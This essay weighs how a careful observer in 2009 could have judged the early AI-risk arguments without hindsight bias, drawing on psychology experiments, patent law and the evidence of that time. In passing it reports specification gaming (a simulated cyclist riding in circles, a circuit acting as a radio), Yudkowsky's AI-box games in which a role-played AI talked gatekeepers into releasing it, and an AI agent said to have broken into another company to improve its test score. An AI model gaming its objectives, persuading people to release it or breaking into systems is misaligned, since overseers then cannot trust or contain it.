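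Trying too hard to think of other outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students the passage about the war in Nepal. Most of the students were also told who had supposedly won, and some of these had to list ways the other side could have won. All the students then estimated the probability of a victory, and those who had been told the winner had to answer as if they didn't know.

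| What the students received | Average estimate for the winning side |
|---|---|
| No outcome | 48.3% |
| The outcome only | 58.2% |
| The outcome, with a request for 2 alternatives | 54.3% |
| The outcome, with a request for 10 alternatives | 68.0% |

Knowing how the war ended raised the students' estimate of how likely that outcome had been by about 10 points, and trying to list ten alternatives doubled that increase to about 20. Students asked for ten listed almost nine on average but found it difficult. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. In their other experiment, with 56 students, the exercise also increased hindsight bias.

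Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives. The experiment provides stronger evidence against attempting ten than for choosing two. Students who listed two gave estimates 3.9 points lower than those who listed none, but each group had only about 20 people, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 9 points either way. Listing two could therefore have removed the whole bias or made it slightly worse.

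People may avoid the backfire if they blame the difficulty of listing alternatives on their own lack of knowledge. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 again increased the bias, except among people who explained the difficulty this way. Most people who now grade the early AI arguments know little about AI research in 2009. If they struggle to imagine how the field could have developed differently, their lack of knowledge is a better explanation than the idea that its development was inevitable.

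The difficulty of listing reasons can also help the grader. Roese and Vohs report that people who had to find ten explanations for what did happen showed less hindsight bias than people who had to find two. A grader who feels sure that language models were bound to appear could try to write down ten separate reasons a person could have given in 2009 for expecting them. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that contracting the brow muscles while thinking about alternatives made the known outcome seem more likely. That result needs repeating on a larger scale before anyone bases advice on it.

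### Writing the prediction down

In a 2007 post on hindsight bias, Yudkowsky recommended a different safeguard, writing predictions down in advance. Many scientists now do this through preregistration, recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. Supporters argue that preregistration guards against hindsight bias, among other things.

Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested that argument in *Preregistration and hindsight bias* and found no support for it. As Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. The correlation between these ratings and preregistration was −0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 0.1 either way, so a strong relation is very unlikely.

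The presenters chose whether to preregister, however, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. They also reported how expected a result felt, which isn't the same as misremembering an earlier prediction. Blank and colleagues concluded more broadly that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. If the presenters had little bias to begin with, preregistration could not have reduced it much.

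A written prediction lets other people check what its writer expected, even if it may not change how the writer feels. If a reader of *The Basic AI Drives* recorded a probability in 2009, that number is better evidence of what they thought then than their memory is now. It doesn't show what they should have thought. To judge that, somebody has to reconstruct the evidence available at the time.

### Ploughs, pedals and drawbridges

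Patent courts routinely have to keep later knowledge out of their judgements. An inventor can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious to a skilled person at the time. By the time a case reaches court, everyone involved has seen the invention, and many good ideas look obvious once explained.

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a patent dispute about a plough, the US Supreme Court told judges to establish three facts before deciding whether an invention had been obvious: what earlier inventions contained, how the new one differed from them, and how much skill an ordinary worker in the field had. Judges could also consider evidence from the period, such as a long-standing need for a solution or the failure of others to find one. If capable people with a strong motive had tried and failed, it is hard to argue that the answer was obvious.

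The same kind of sign exists for the early AI arguments. Claim 2 is that intelligence does not bring good values with it. Yudkowsky believed the opposite in 1998, when he was already devoted to the subject. His mistake is good evidence that the claim was not obvious then, though it may seem like a truism to someone who has read about the incidents of 2026. The mistake is no evidence that the claim is true, since a false idea can be just as hard to think of.

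The appeals court that hears US patent cases developed a stricter defence against hindsight. It called a combination of known parts obvious only if it found some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine them. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court accepted that hindsight was a danger but ruled that the appeals court had applied its test too rigidly, because skilled people have common sense and don't publish everything they know.

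Graders of old arguments have to make the same trade-off. Requiring every objection to appear in a document from before 2010 would keep out a lot of hindsight, but it would also exclude points that any attentive reader could have made. For example, a reader in 2008 could have noticed that Omohundro's chess robot needs a long-lasting goal before it has a reason to protect itself, even if nobody had published the objection. However, hindsight bias also leads people to say that any attentive reader could have seen a point. An objection without a dated source should therefore count only if it needs no fact or concept from after the cut-off date.

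People may not be able to follow legal rules against hindsight. In 2006, the legal scholar Gregory Mandel found that mock jurors who already knew about an invention were much more likely to call it obvious than those who knew only the problem and the earlier technology. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, an explicit warning about hindsight barely changed the proportion of negligence verdicts.

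Keeping information from jurors is a more promising method than telling them to disregard it. In US federal courts, for instance, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. By the same reasoning, the pauses and safeguards that AI companies introduced in 2026 don't show that a sceptic was careless in 2009. But some later knowledge can't be withheld, because jurors in an accident case know that the accident happened, and anyone grading the early arguments knows about ChatGPT.

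### A reader who has never heard of ChatGPT

A language model trained only on text written by the end of 2009 could in principle assess early AI risk arguments without the influence of later events, because its knowledge comes from its training text. Researchers have begun to build models with such date limits. One could give such a model Omohundro's paper and ask it for objections to the argument, or ask what people at the time meant by "artificial intelligence".

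Text from after the cut-off date is hard to exclude completely. A web page from 2008 may contain a correction or a reader's comment from 2015, and a scanned book may have a modern preface. If just 1 document in 1,000 were misdated and came from after the cut-off, a collection of 10 million would include 10,000 later documents. Some of those might describe the events that were meant to be kept from the model.

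Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. Developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing a text. If people in 2026 write those examples, or use a current model to write them, they can pass on today's ideas of what a sensible answer about AI risk sounds like. This would make the model's judgement partly modern even if all the old documents were correctly dated.

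The question itself can reveal the outcome. Asking in 2026 whether an AI agent might break into another company to improve its test score hints that this happened, because the event is what prompted the question. A fairer test would mix that question with equally detailed ones about events that never occurred. The same precaution would help with human judges.

Asking an ordinary modern model to answer as if it were 2009 is a much worse method, because it puts the model in the position of Fischhoff's students, who knew the outcome and had to answer as if they didn't. The models that graded Yudkowsky's chapter for Muehlhauser had the same problem. Tests of AI forecasting also have it when they use questions about past events, since a model may appear to predict an election when the result was in its training data. Limiting the model to web pages from before the event doesn't fully solve the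 problem, because website owners update old pages without changing the date, and a search engine may rank a page highly because its subject later became important.

A grader can test a model whose training data supposedly ends at a certain date by asking it about surprising events after that date. If the model gives a high probability to a computer beating the best human Go players in 2016, its training data probably includes later text. A low probability is reassuring but doesn't prove that the data contains no other later information.

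Even a model trained on no later text would imitate what people wrote by 2009, including their mistakes, whereas the grader wants to know what a careful person should have concluded. That writing also probably underrepresents people who thought AI catastrophe was absurd, since they had little reason to write about it. Such a model would be useful for finding forgotten objections and for noticing when a grader has read a modern meaning into an old word, but it would be a poor source for the credence itself.

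### A procedure for going back to 2009

Nobody appears to have tested the following steps together, but each has some support from the experiments or from legal practice.

The first step is to set a cutoff date, here 31 December 2009, and list every piece of evidence with the date a reader could first have seen it. In an earlier report, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff recommended being as explicit as possible about past events, because people who rely on a general impression notice the cases that fit a pattern and overlook the rest. For example, they remember a psychic's prediction that came before a disaster but forget the predictions that no disaster followed. The list therefore has to include evidence that AI would disappoint as well as evidence that it would succeed.

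Sorting the material by date is less simple than it sounds, as some of the texts from the debate about early AI risk show.

| Material | Date | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's mailing-list message on machine morality | 1998 | As evidence. It was public at the time, even though a critic drew attention to it much later. |
| Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* | 2008 | As evidence. |
| Hanson's blog posts against Yudkowsky | 2008 | As evidence of what critics thought. |
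| Hanson's remark about IBM Watson's quiz victory | 2011 or later | Leave it out, although it belongs to the same debate. |
| Soares's remark that extracting human preferences would be hard | 2016 | Leave it out. |
| 1a3orn's scorecard for the debate | 2023 | Only as a guide to the original texts. |

Fischhoff's report also suggests a way to check the remaining items. Stock-market analysts had identified one pattern in share prices that was supposed to come before a fall and another that was supposed to come before a rise. He compared the charts and found that the patterns looked essentially the same until the price moved. Similarly, a grader can ask whether a passage that now seems prophetic gave readers in 2009 any reason to expect what happened rather than a stall in AI research.

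The next step is to read the critics of the time in their own words, before reading what later authors wrote about them. Hibbard's objection to the molecular smiling faces, for example, is easy to dismiss in a one-sentence summary. The reader also needs to distinguish critics who examined an argument from experts who ignored it. If a hundred AI researchers never read *The Basic AI Drives*, their silence is not evidence that they looked for a flaw and found none, or that they had a good answer.

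A grader can then argue for outcomes that did not happen. The early AI arguments need at least two such exercises, because knowing that AI became very capable makes the warnings look better, while knowing that no catastrophe has happened makes them look worse. The grader could write one paragraph on how AI research might have stalled after 2009, perhaps because neural networks stopped improving and investors gave up, and another on how a catastrophe might have happened before 2026. Two or three alternatives are enough, given the results for the students who had to find ten.

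The final step is to write down a range for the credence before comparing the arguments with events. The order matters because earlier answers tend to influence later ones. The psychologists who had people judge the same scenarios under both hindsight and foresight instructions asked them two weeks later to set the outcomes aside again. Their estimates for the actual outcome averaged 63 percent where they had last answered with it in front of them, and 54 percent where they had last answered without it.

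A range is better than a single number because the grader can't know how much hindsight remains in an estimate. Suppose a grader concludes that a careful reader in 2009 could have given a claim a credence of 5 to 20 percent (the numbers are invented). Hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it in Fischhoff's experiments, so the grader can halve the odds at the lower end and double those at the upper end, which widens the range to about 3 to 33 percent. If the verdict on the argument is the same across the wider range, the remaining bias probably doesn't matter much. If the verdict changes within the range, the grader should say so and leave the range as it is, even when later events make one end look much better.

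## What could a careful observer have known at the end of 2009?

At the end of 2009, a reader of the early AI risk arguments could find plenty of evidence about what AI could do, but evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous was much harder to find because no powerful AI existed.

### Better at chess than at telling cats from dogs

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twelve years later, a program running on a mobile phone won a chess tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. Go was still much harder for computers. In 2008 a program called MoGo defeated a professional, but only with a nine-stone head start. Each of these programs could only play its own game, so their wins were weak evidence that machines would ever match people's general abilities.

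Computers had also become useful for working with text. Millions of people relied on search engines, and in 2006 Peter Norvig, who directed research at Google, pointed out that a program could translate between Arabic and English reasonably well although nobody on the research team spoke Arabic. Such programs learned which English phrases usually matched which Arabic ones by comparing a vast number of texts that people had already translated, which required no theory of what a sentence meant.

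Driverless cars improved especially fast. In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver, and the best entrant got stuck after about seven. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. Two years later, six finished a course that included street traffic. But the desert race organisers gave each team a list of map coordinates, and a car mainly had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles without having to identify them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Bart Selman later described Stanley, the 2005 winner, as having driven around "blind".

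Recognising objects was a serious weakness of computer programs. In 2007, Microsoft researchers proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs. People almost always passed. The following year, the computer scientist Philippe Golle trained a program that classified a single photograph correctly 82.7 percent of the time. Passing the test required classifying all 12 correctly, which the program would do only about 10 percent of the time (0.827^12).

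Computers were no better at conversation. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that no program had come close to fooling 30 percent of trained judges for five minutes, which Alan Turing had expected a computer to do by 2000. The same chapter mentions a program that graded exam essays and agreed with human graders 97 percent of the time, about as often as two human graders agree with each other. Success at one task was evidently a poor guide to what a machine could do at another, and a reader who knew only about the essay grader might have wrongly concluded that computers understood prose.

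*AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006), an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, gave general readers a fair summary of what AI could do. It listed calculus, chess, some success at translating languages, and robots that could vacuum without help.

### What the experts expected

The conference in the headline was AI@50, which Dartmouth College held in July 2006 to mark 50 years since the summer project that launched AI as a field. In a poll, participants said when they thought computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never", so at most 18 percent expected it sooner.

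This is weak evidence against claim 1, that machines can far exceed human intelligence, although it looks strong. Nobody seems to know how many people answered. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the respondents as a hand-picked group of academic researchers, but Muehlhauser suspected that many were college students. He may be right, since DARPA paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend. The wording also matters, because "every aspect" of human intelligence could include consciousness. A machine might be dangerous without being conscious, and some of the people who answered "never" might have agreed.

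Five veterans of the 1956 project attended, and an observer could have found support among them for very different views. John McCarthy, who had named the field, thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought it would not arrive by then. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff expected really smart machines fairly soon and thought the danger was political, because they would give so much power to individuals and governments. Marvin Minsky was more concerned that too few students were pursuing ideas of their own.

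The most authoritative statement came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008, and AAAI asked it to consider the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that built Stanley.

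In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published a panel's interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, but its members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and work out how likely it was.

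A reader in 2009 had good reason to take the panel seriously, since its members knew far more about AI than most of the people who were worried. But the interim report refers to a rationale for the scientists' "overall comfort" without setting it out, and it names Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but not Good, Bostrom, Omohundro or Yudkowsky. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the report whether the panel had found a flaw in these four writers' arguments or simply thought the machines they described were too far away to worry about. Only the first would weaken claims 2 to 4.

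About five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no urgent need for action and that the warnings had seemed alarmist and had come from outside AI. Many researchers had changed their minds by then, so he could have exaggerated the change. The warnings hadn't all come from outsiders. Omohundro was a computer scientist, as was Edward Fredkin, who discussed the difficulty of controlling machines smarter than people in a 1979 book, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

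The panel's report discusses how criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. It warns that AI methods might one day learn about people and organisations and then perform "costly actions in a sophisticated and potentially secretive manner". Readers today could easily mistake this passage for a prediction of the Hugging Face attack, but nobody ordered that attack, which makes it a different danger from the one the panel described.

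Researchers who were trying to build general AI expected it sooner, and some feared it more. Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2009. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for a machine that could pass as human in conversation as 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. Four of the 21 put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60 percent, whether the builder was an open-source project, the US military or a private company.

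People who attend such a conference are likely to think its goal is within reach, so their dates were probably earlier than experts in general would have given. The results also came out in February 2010, just after the cut-off date, so a careful reader could have learned them in time only by asking the participants. The results show that informed opinion in 2009 was more divided than the AAAI panel's summary suggests, but the reader couldn't be expected to have known them.

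### Fifty years of missed dates

AI researchers had promised a great deal before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In the 1950s the US government paid for research on machine translation of Russian scientific papers. It cancelled the funding after an official report in 1966 found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, but the project never met its goals. Expert systems, programs that followed rules supplied by specialists, had grown into a business worth billions of dollars by 1988, but many of the companies then failed.

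The pattern continued through 2009. In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At a conference in autumn 2009, he said he had seven years left if people really tried, according to The New Atlantis (2009).

This record was a good reason to distrust anyone who gave a date. It was a weaker reason to think the predicted machines would never be built, because several forecasts had come true late. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. If every forecast slipped by the same factor, a machine predicted in 20 years would arrive in 80, within the lifetime of some children born in 2009. But one example can't establish a general rule, and nobody could know which forecasts would come true at all.

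The record of early predictions also partly reflects which researchers were most outspoken. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and most of them expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years. By the end of 2009 that forecast had not yet been proved wrong. A sceptic who quoted only Simon would have made the whole field look more reckless than it was.

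Most of the early risk arguments contain no dates, so the missed deadlines count against them less than against Simon. A reader could reasonably conclude from the record that there was probably plenty of time to study the problem. That makes a warning less urgent, but no less likely to be true.

### Signs that look decisive now

Anyone who knows how AI developed can pick out five publications from before 2010 and arrange them into a path to ChatGPT.

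Accounts of the path to modern AI usually start with neural networks, programs made of many simple units connected in layers. Training strengthens some connections and weakens others until the network gives better answers. Researchers had found networks with many layers hard to train. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could first train one layer at a time to capture patterns in the layer below, then adjust the whole network. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their network had an error rate of 1.25 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine, a popular rival method. The advance now seems to have opened an era, but the improvement on this test was only 15 digits. Researchers later found other ways to train deep networks and largely stopped using the layer-by-layer method, so even a reader who recognised its importance might have wrongly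 expected later progress to depend on it.

Two of the other publications are about data. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The programs were still improving when the training text reached a billion words, and simple methods with more text could beat better methods with less. Alon Halevy, Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google generalised the point in 2009 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which recommended simple models and enormous amounts of text from the web.

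Early writers on AI risk were not describing anything like ChatGPT. The models in a 2007 Google paper, "Large Language Models in Machine Translation", counted how often short sequences of words occurred in up to two trillion words of text, but a modern reader can easily mistake the phrase "large language models" for a prediction of today's systems.

The fourth publication, from 2009, describes how Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained deep networks on graphics chips developed for video games. For a network with 100 million adjustable connections, the chips cut the training time from several weeks to about a day. Ng was also on the AAAI panel that produced the sceptical report, so at least one member knew about this work first-hand. The report doesn't give each member's opinion, and Ng may have disagreed with the others or seen no link between faster training and an intelligence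 explosion.

The last is ImageNet, a collection of more than 3 million labelled images in over 5,000 categories, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009. According to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, deep networks came into wide use after one of them succeeded on ImageNet in 2012. In 2009, nobody had yet used the collection to show anything remarkable.

Other signs from the same years pointed in other directions.

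| Sign that now looks decisive | What contemporaries made of it | A rival sign from the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's deep networks, 2006 | A promising revival. One of his co-authors spoke about it at AI@50, but many researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and analyse. | In 2009 a team won the million-dollar Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings by blending hundreds of models. Combining many methods seemed to be the way to win. |
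| Banko and Brill on data, 2001 | A reason to collect more text for specific language tasks. | In the same year, Tim Berners-Lee and others proposed a Semantic Web, in which people would label web pages so that machines could reason about them. |
| Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009 | A case for simple statistics in search, speech and translation. | Wolfram Alpha opened in May 2009. It answered questions from facts that its staff had collected and checked. |
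| Deep networks on graphics chips, 2009 | A practical speed-up for a minority method. | In November 2009, IBM announced a brain simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led a rival project, called it a hoax. |
| ImageNet, 2009 | A useful resource, which its creators presented as a poster at a computer vision conference. | In April 2009, an evolutionary program rediscovered laws of motion from measurements of swinging pendulums. |

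A reader in 2009 might have found the pendulum program more exciting than the poster. The program had apparently done some science, and the leading journal *Science* had published the work.

### Many roads to human-level AI

Researchers had not agreed on how to build artificial general intelligence. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel sorted the existing attempts into eight groups and observed that none had yet succeeded.

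Most of the ambitious projects had been symbolic, meaning that programmers represented knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Cyc was the largest. Pennachin and Goertzel thought its database might be useful one day but contained very little of what a mind needs to know. Symbolic systems did have the advantage that people could read their contents, so claim 4, about specifying human values, would have looked like a problem of writing the right statements.

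Another proposal was to copy the brain, so that nobody would have to understand intelligence first. In 2008 Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg published a plan for this, called whole brain emulation. But biologists had published a map of the 302 neurons in a tiny worm in 1986, and more than 20 years later nobody had used it to build a convincing working copy of the worm's mind.

Evolutionary methods start with many random programs, keep the ones that perform best, and combine or alter them to make the next generation. These methods had produced some striking designs, but Pennachin and Goertzel managed to repeat one researcher's results on a puzzle with movable blocks only for five blocks or fewer.

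Self-rewriting programs came closest to what Good and Yudkowsky had imagined. Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a "Gödel machine", which would search for mathematical proofs that a change to its own code would help it achieve its goal, and make the change once it found one. Nobody had a practical version, because such proofs are so hard to find. If AI had developed this way, sudden self-improvement on a single computer would have been more plausible than for systems that need months of training on expensive hardware. A reader's view of claim 5, that change may be too fast to correct a mistake, therefore depended partly on what kind of AI they expected.

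Neural networks were on the list too, but Pennachin and Goertzel knew of fewer attempts to build general AI with them. In 2009 Hitzler and Kühnberger wrote in *The Importance of Being Neural-Symbolic* that handling symbolic knowledge at the level general AI requires was "way outside the scope" of current neural networks. They still saw a use for neural networks, which they wanted to combine with logic.

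A majority of participants in the 2009 survey preferred combining techniques to relying on any one of them (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*). Pennachin and Goertzel also favoured combining techniques and were building such a system, but they warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects were unreliable. Their forecast was good mainly because it was modest. They said that in ten years people might sort the field differently or reach general AI by a method that none of the chapters described.

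### Why the winner looks inevitable

Neural networks had disappointed people twice. Interest collapsed after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of network, the perceptron, could not learn to recognise when two inputs differed. It revived in the 1980s with a better training method, then faded again as other methods overtook it. In 2009 a third revival looked as if it might disappoint too. Selman has said that nobody predicted the breakthrough that followed and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

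To foresee large language models in 2009, a reader had to guess that deep networks would keep improving as they grew, that the lesson about data would carry over from text to images, that graphics chips would become cheap and fast enough, and that a network that learned to predict text would acquire many other skills. If a reader had given each guess a 50 percent chance and treated the four as independent, the chance that all of them were true would have been 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. They probably weren't independent, since success with one makes the next more plausible, so a higher number would also have been reasonable. Someone who knows that all four turned out to be true can easily overlook how uncertain they were in 2009.

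Perfect foresight about deep learning would have made a reader more confident in claim 1 and perhaps led them to expect an earlier date. But they still would not have known what goals a powerful network would have, or whether people could correct it in time.

### What was there to know about danger?

Claims 3 and 4 were nearly impossible to test in 2009. To resist being switched off, a machine needs a goal, some representation of itself and of the switch, and a way to act on them. Deep Blue searched through chess positions, which represented neither the machine nor its switch. Omohundro and his critics would both have predicted that it would let people switch it off, so the fact that it did was almost no evidence for either side (the likelihood ratio was about 1).

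There was some small-scale evidence that machines could satisfy an instruction in unwanted ways. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an evolutionary program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its circuits acted as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers.

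Both cases support the idea behind claim 4, that a machine can meet its specification without doing what its makers meant. They are weak evidence about catastrophe, because the researchers noticed the problem and could easily fix it. Neither program understood what anyone wanted, so the cases can't show how a machine that did understand would behave.

Yudkowsky had tried to study a different part of the problem with his "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI that could communicate only by text and another person decided whether to let it out. He persuaded three people to release him, in two games in 2002 and one in 2005, but in 2008 he wrote that he had lost two later games. He kept the conversations secret. A few games between people who already shared an interest in the subject show, unsurprisingly, that a persuasive person can sometimes talk his way out.

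Ordinary computer crime was probably better evidence that escaped software could be hard to stop. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers, interfered with security updates, and was still spreading a year later despite an organised effort against it. People had written it to do this, so it was evidence about how well safeguards work, not about what goals an AI would have.

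The remaining evidence was argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's work, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between strangers. Timelines Wiki lists two writers outside their circle. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose when people cannot interfere fast enough to correct it. In 2004 the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed AI in a book on catastrophes, and his analysis seems to have been independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. Posner and Bostrom both saw a danger, but Posner worried more that machines would reconsider their goals and refuse orders, whereas Bostrom expected a machine to keep whatever goal it started with.

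### Three readers at the end of 2009

Suppose that an AI researcher, a philosopher and an informed lay reader all tried to judge the early arguments on New Year's Eve.

The researcher knew how easily programs failed outside the conditions their makers had tested, and Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called the field's progress "somewhat disappointing". This knowledge bore directly on how far away powerful AI was, but it was much less useful for judging claims 2 to 4, which concern machines unlike any the researcher had built. Researchers who wanted to hear the panel's reasoning could attend a one-hour session scheduled for 15 July at IJCAI (2009), a major AI conference.

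A careful observer could also have read the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, which came out on 11 December 2009. It discussed whether success in AI could mean the end of the human race, and it cited both Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper. After that, it was hard to call the subject too disreputable to discuss, although a few pages in a book of more than 1,100 are not an endorsement.

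The philosopher was better placed to check the reasoning, but would have had to set aside some famous objections. John Searle had argued that there is no more reason to think a computer simulation of a mind has a mind than to expect a simulated storm to get anyone wet. Even if he was right about consciousness, his argument gives no reassurance about AI risk, because a machine that only simulates wanting to win could still take the steps needed to win. Hubert Dreyfus had argued that human skill depends on background know-how that no set of rules can capture, which was a serious objection to symbolic AI. But in 1986 he and his brother had themselves suggested that a neural network might acquire expertise from a vast library of cases, though they doubted that anyone knew how to give it the background knowledge it would need.

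A careful philosopher could have found the main gaps in the early arguments, such as the chess robot's need for a long-lasting goal, without special knowledge of computers. But the philosopher would have needed the researcher's help to make a good estimate of when such machines might exist.

The lay reader mostly had to decide whom to trust, and the signals were confusing. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned about robots and other new technologies in *Wired* in 2000, and Kurzweil's cheerful book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. In July 2009 the *New York Times* reported on the AAAI panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". A month later, Horvitz and Selman reported in a summary that the scientists were mostly not worried. The lay reader might also have seen an account of Goertzel's talk in *The New Atlantis*, which included jokes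 about his long hair and jeans. Impressions like this affect which ideas people examine, even though his appearance had nothing to do with whether he was right.

The lay reader would have been sensible to rely on the panel's view that a catastrophe was neither close nor likely, but not to dismiss the subject as nonsense, because the same panel wanted more research on it. The three readers had different evidence and skills, so they could reasonably have reached different credences, though none had grounds for near-certainty either way.

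### The evidence by date

The entries below cover only what a reader could have known by the end of 2009. Counting them would be misleading because several arguments share an origin and some events were only weak evidence. "For" means the evidence favoured taking the risk seriously, which required much less than believing that a catastrophe would happen.

| Date | Evidence | For or against | What it was worth in 2009 |
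|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon predicts a computer chess champion within ten years. | Against urgency | Moderate. His date was 30 years too early, but a machine did eventually win. |
| 1960 | Wiener warns about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. | For | Slight. It shows that the worry did not begin with a small group in the 2000s. |
| 1965 | Good argues that machines could design better machines. | For | Slight. The argument has no dates and assumes that the first such machine exists. |
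| 1966 | An official US report finds no prospect of useful machine translation soon. | Against urgency | Slight, since translation programs were working fairly well by 2006. |
| 1982 to early 1990s | Japan's Fifth Generation project misses its goals. | Against urgency | Moderate. Money and determination had not been enough. |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov. | For claim 1 | Slight. The machine could only play chess. |
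| 1998 and 2002 | A simulated cyclist rides in circles, and a circuit meant to oscillate acts as a radio. | For claim 4 | Slight. The failures were real but harmless and easy to fix. |
| 2003 to 2008 | Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky publish the main arguments for claims 2 to 5. | For | It depends on the reasoning. They had almost no observations to support it. |
| 2004 | Posner reaches a similar worry by a partly different argument. | For | Slight to moderate, because he seems to have worked independently. |
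| 2004 to 2007 | Driverless cars go from about seven miles of desert to street traffic. | For claim 1 | Moderate. Progress could be fast once a task was well defined. |
| 2006 | In the AI@50 poll, 82 percent answer "more than 50 years" or "never". | Against urgency | Slight. The respondents are unknown and the question was very demanding. |
| 2006 to 2009 | Hinton's networks, faster training on graphics chips, and ImageNet appear. | For claim 1 | Slight at the time. Rival methods had equally promising results. |
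| 2007 | Pennachin and Goertzel find no successful approach to general AI. | Against urgency | Moderate, especially as both wanted general AI to succeed. |
| 2008 | Hanson argues that many AI projects would advance together. | Against part of claim 5 | Moderate. It makes a single runaway machine less likely, but doesn't show that many machines would be safe. |
| 2008 to 2009 | The Conficker worm spreads despite an organised defence. | For | Slight. Software can be hard to contain, but people had designed this worm to spread. |
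| August 2009 | The AAAI panel doubts both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, but recommends research. | Mostly against | Moderate. The members were well informed, but the interim report doesn't give their reasons. |
| December 2009 | The standard AI textbook discusses the risk and cites Yudkowsky and Omohundro. | For | Slight. It made the question respectable without answering it. |
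| By the end of 2009 | No AI system has tried to avoid being switched off. | Neither | Almost nothing. No existing system could have tried. |

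## When does a correct bold forecast show skill?

In 2015 Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and most of the people he talked to wanted to discuss AI risk. He then wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do a lot for the world's poorest people. In April 2026 he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had plainly been wrong, and that he now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago "much, much more".

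Matthews credits these people with being open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important and would probably improve quickly, not with making one shared forecast that came true. They disagreed with one another then and still do, and two of the three he singles out, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, weren't yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015. Being open to AI's importance is sensible whether the chance of it is 10 percent or 90 percent, so AI's later importance is weak evidence about how good anyone's probability estimates were.

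His new trust also changes his beliefs less than the phrase suggests. He says that in 2015 he would have dismissed a forecast of 30 percent annual economic growth outright, but now his first reaction is "extreme skepticism". He mostly argues for listening to these people, which requires much less evidence than believing them.

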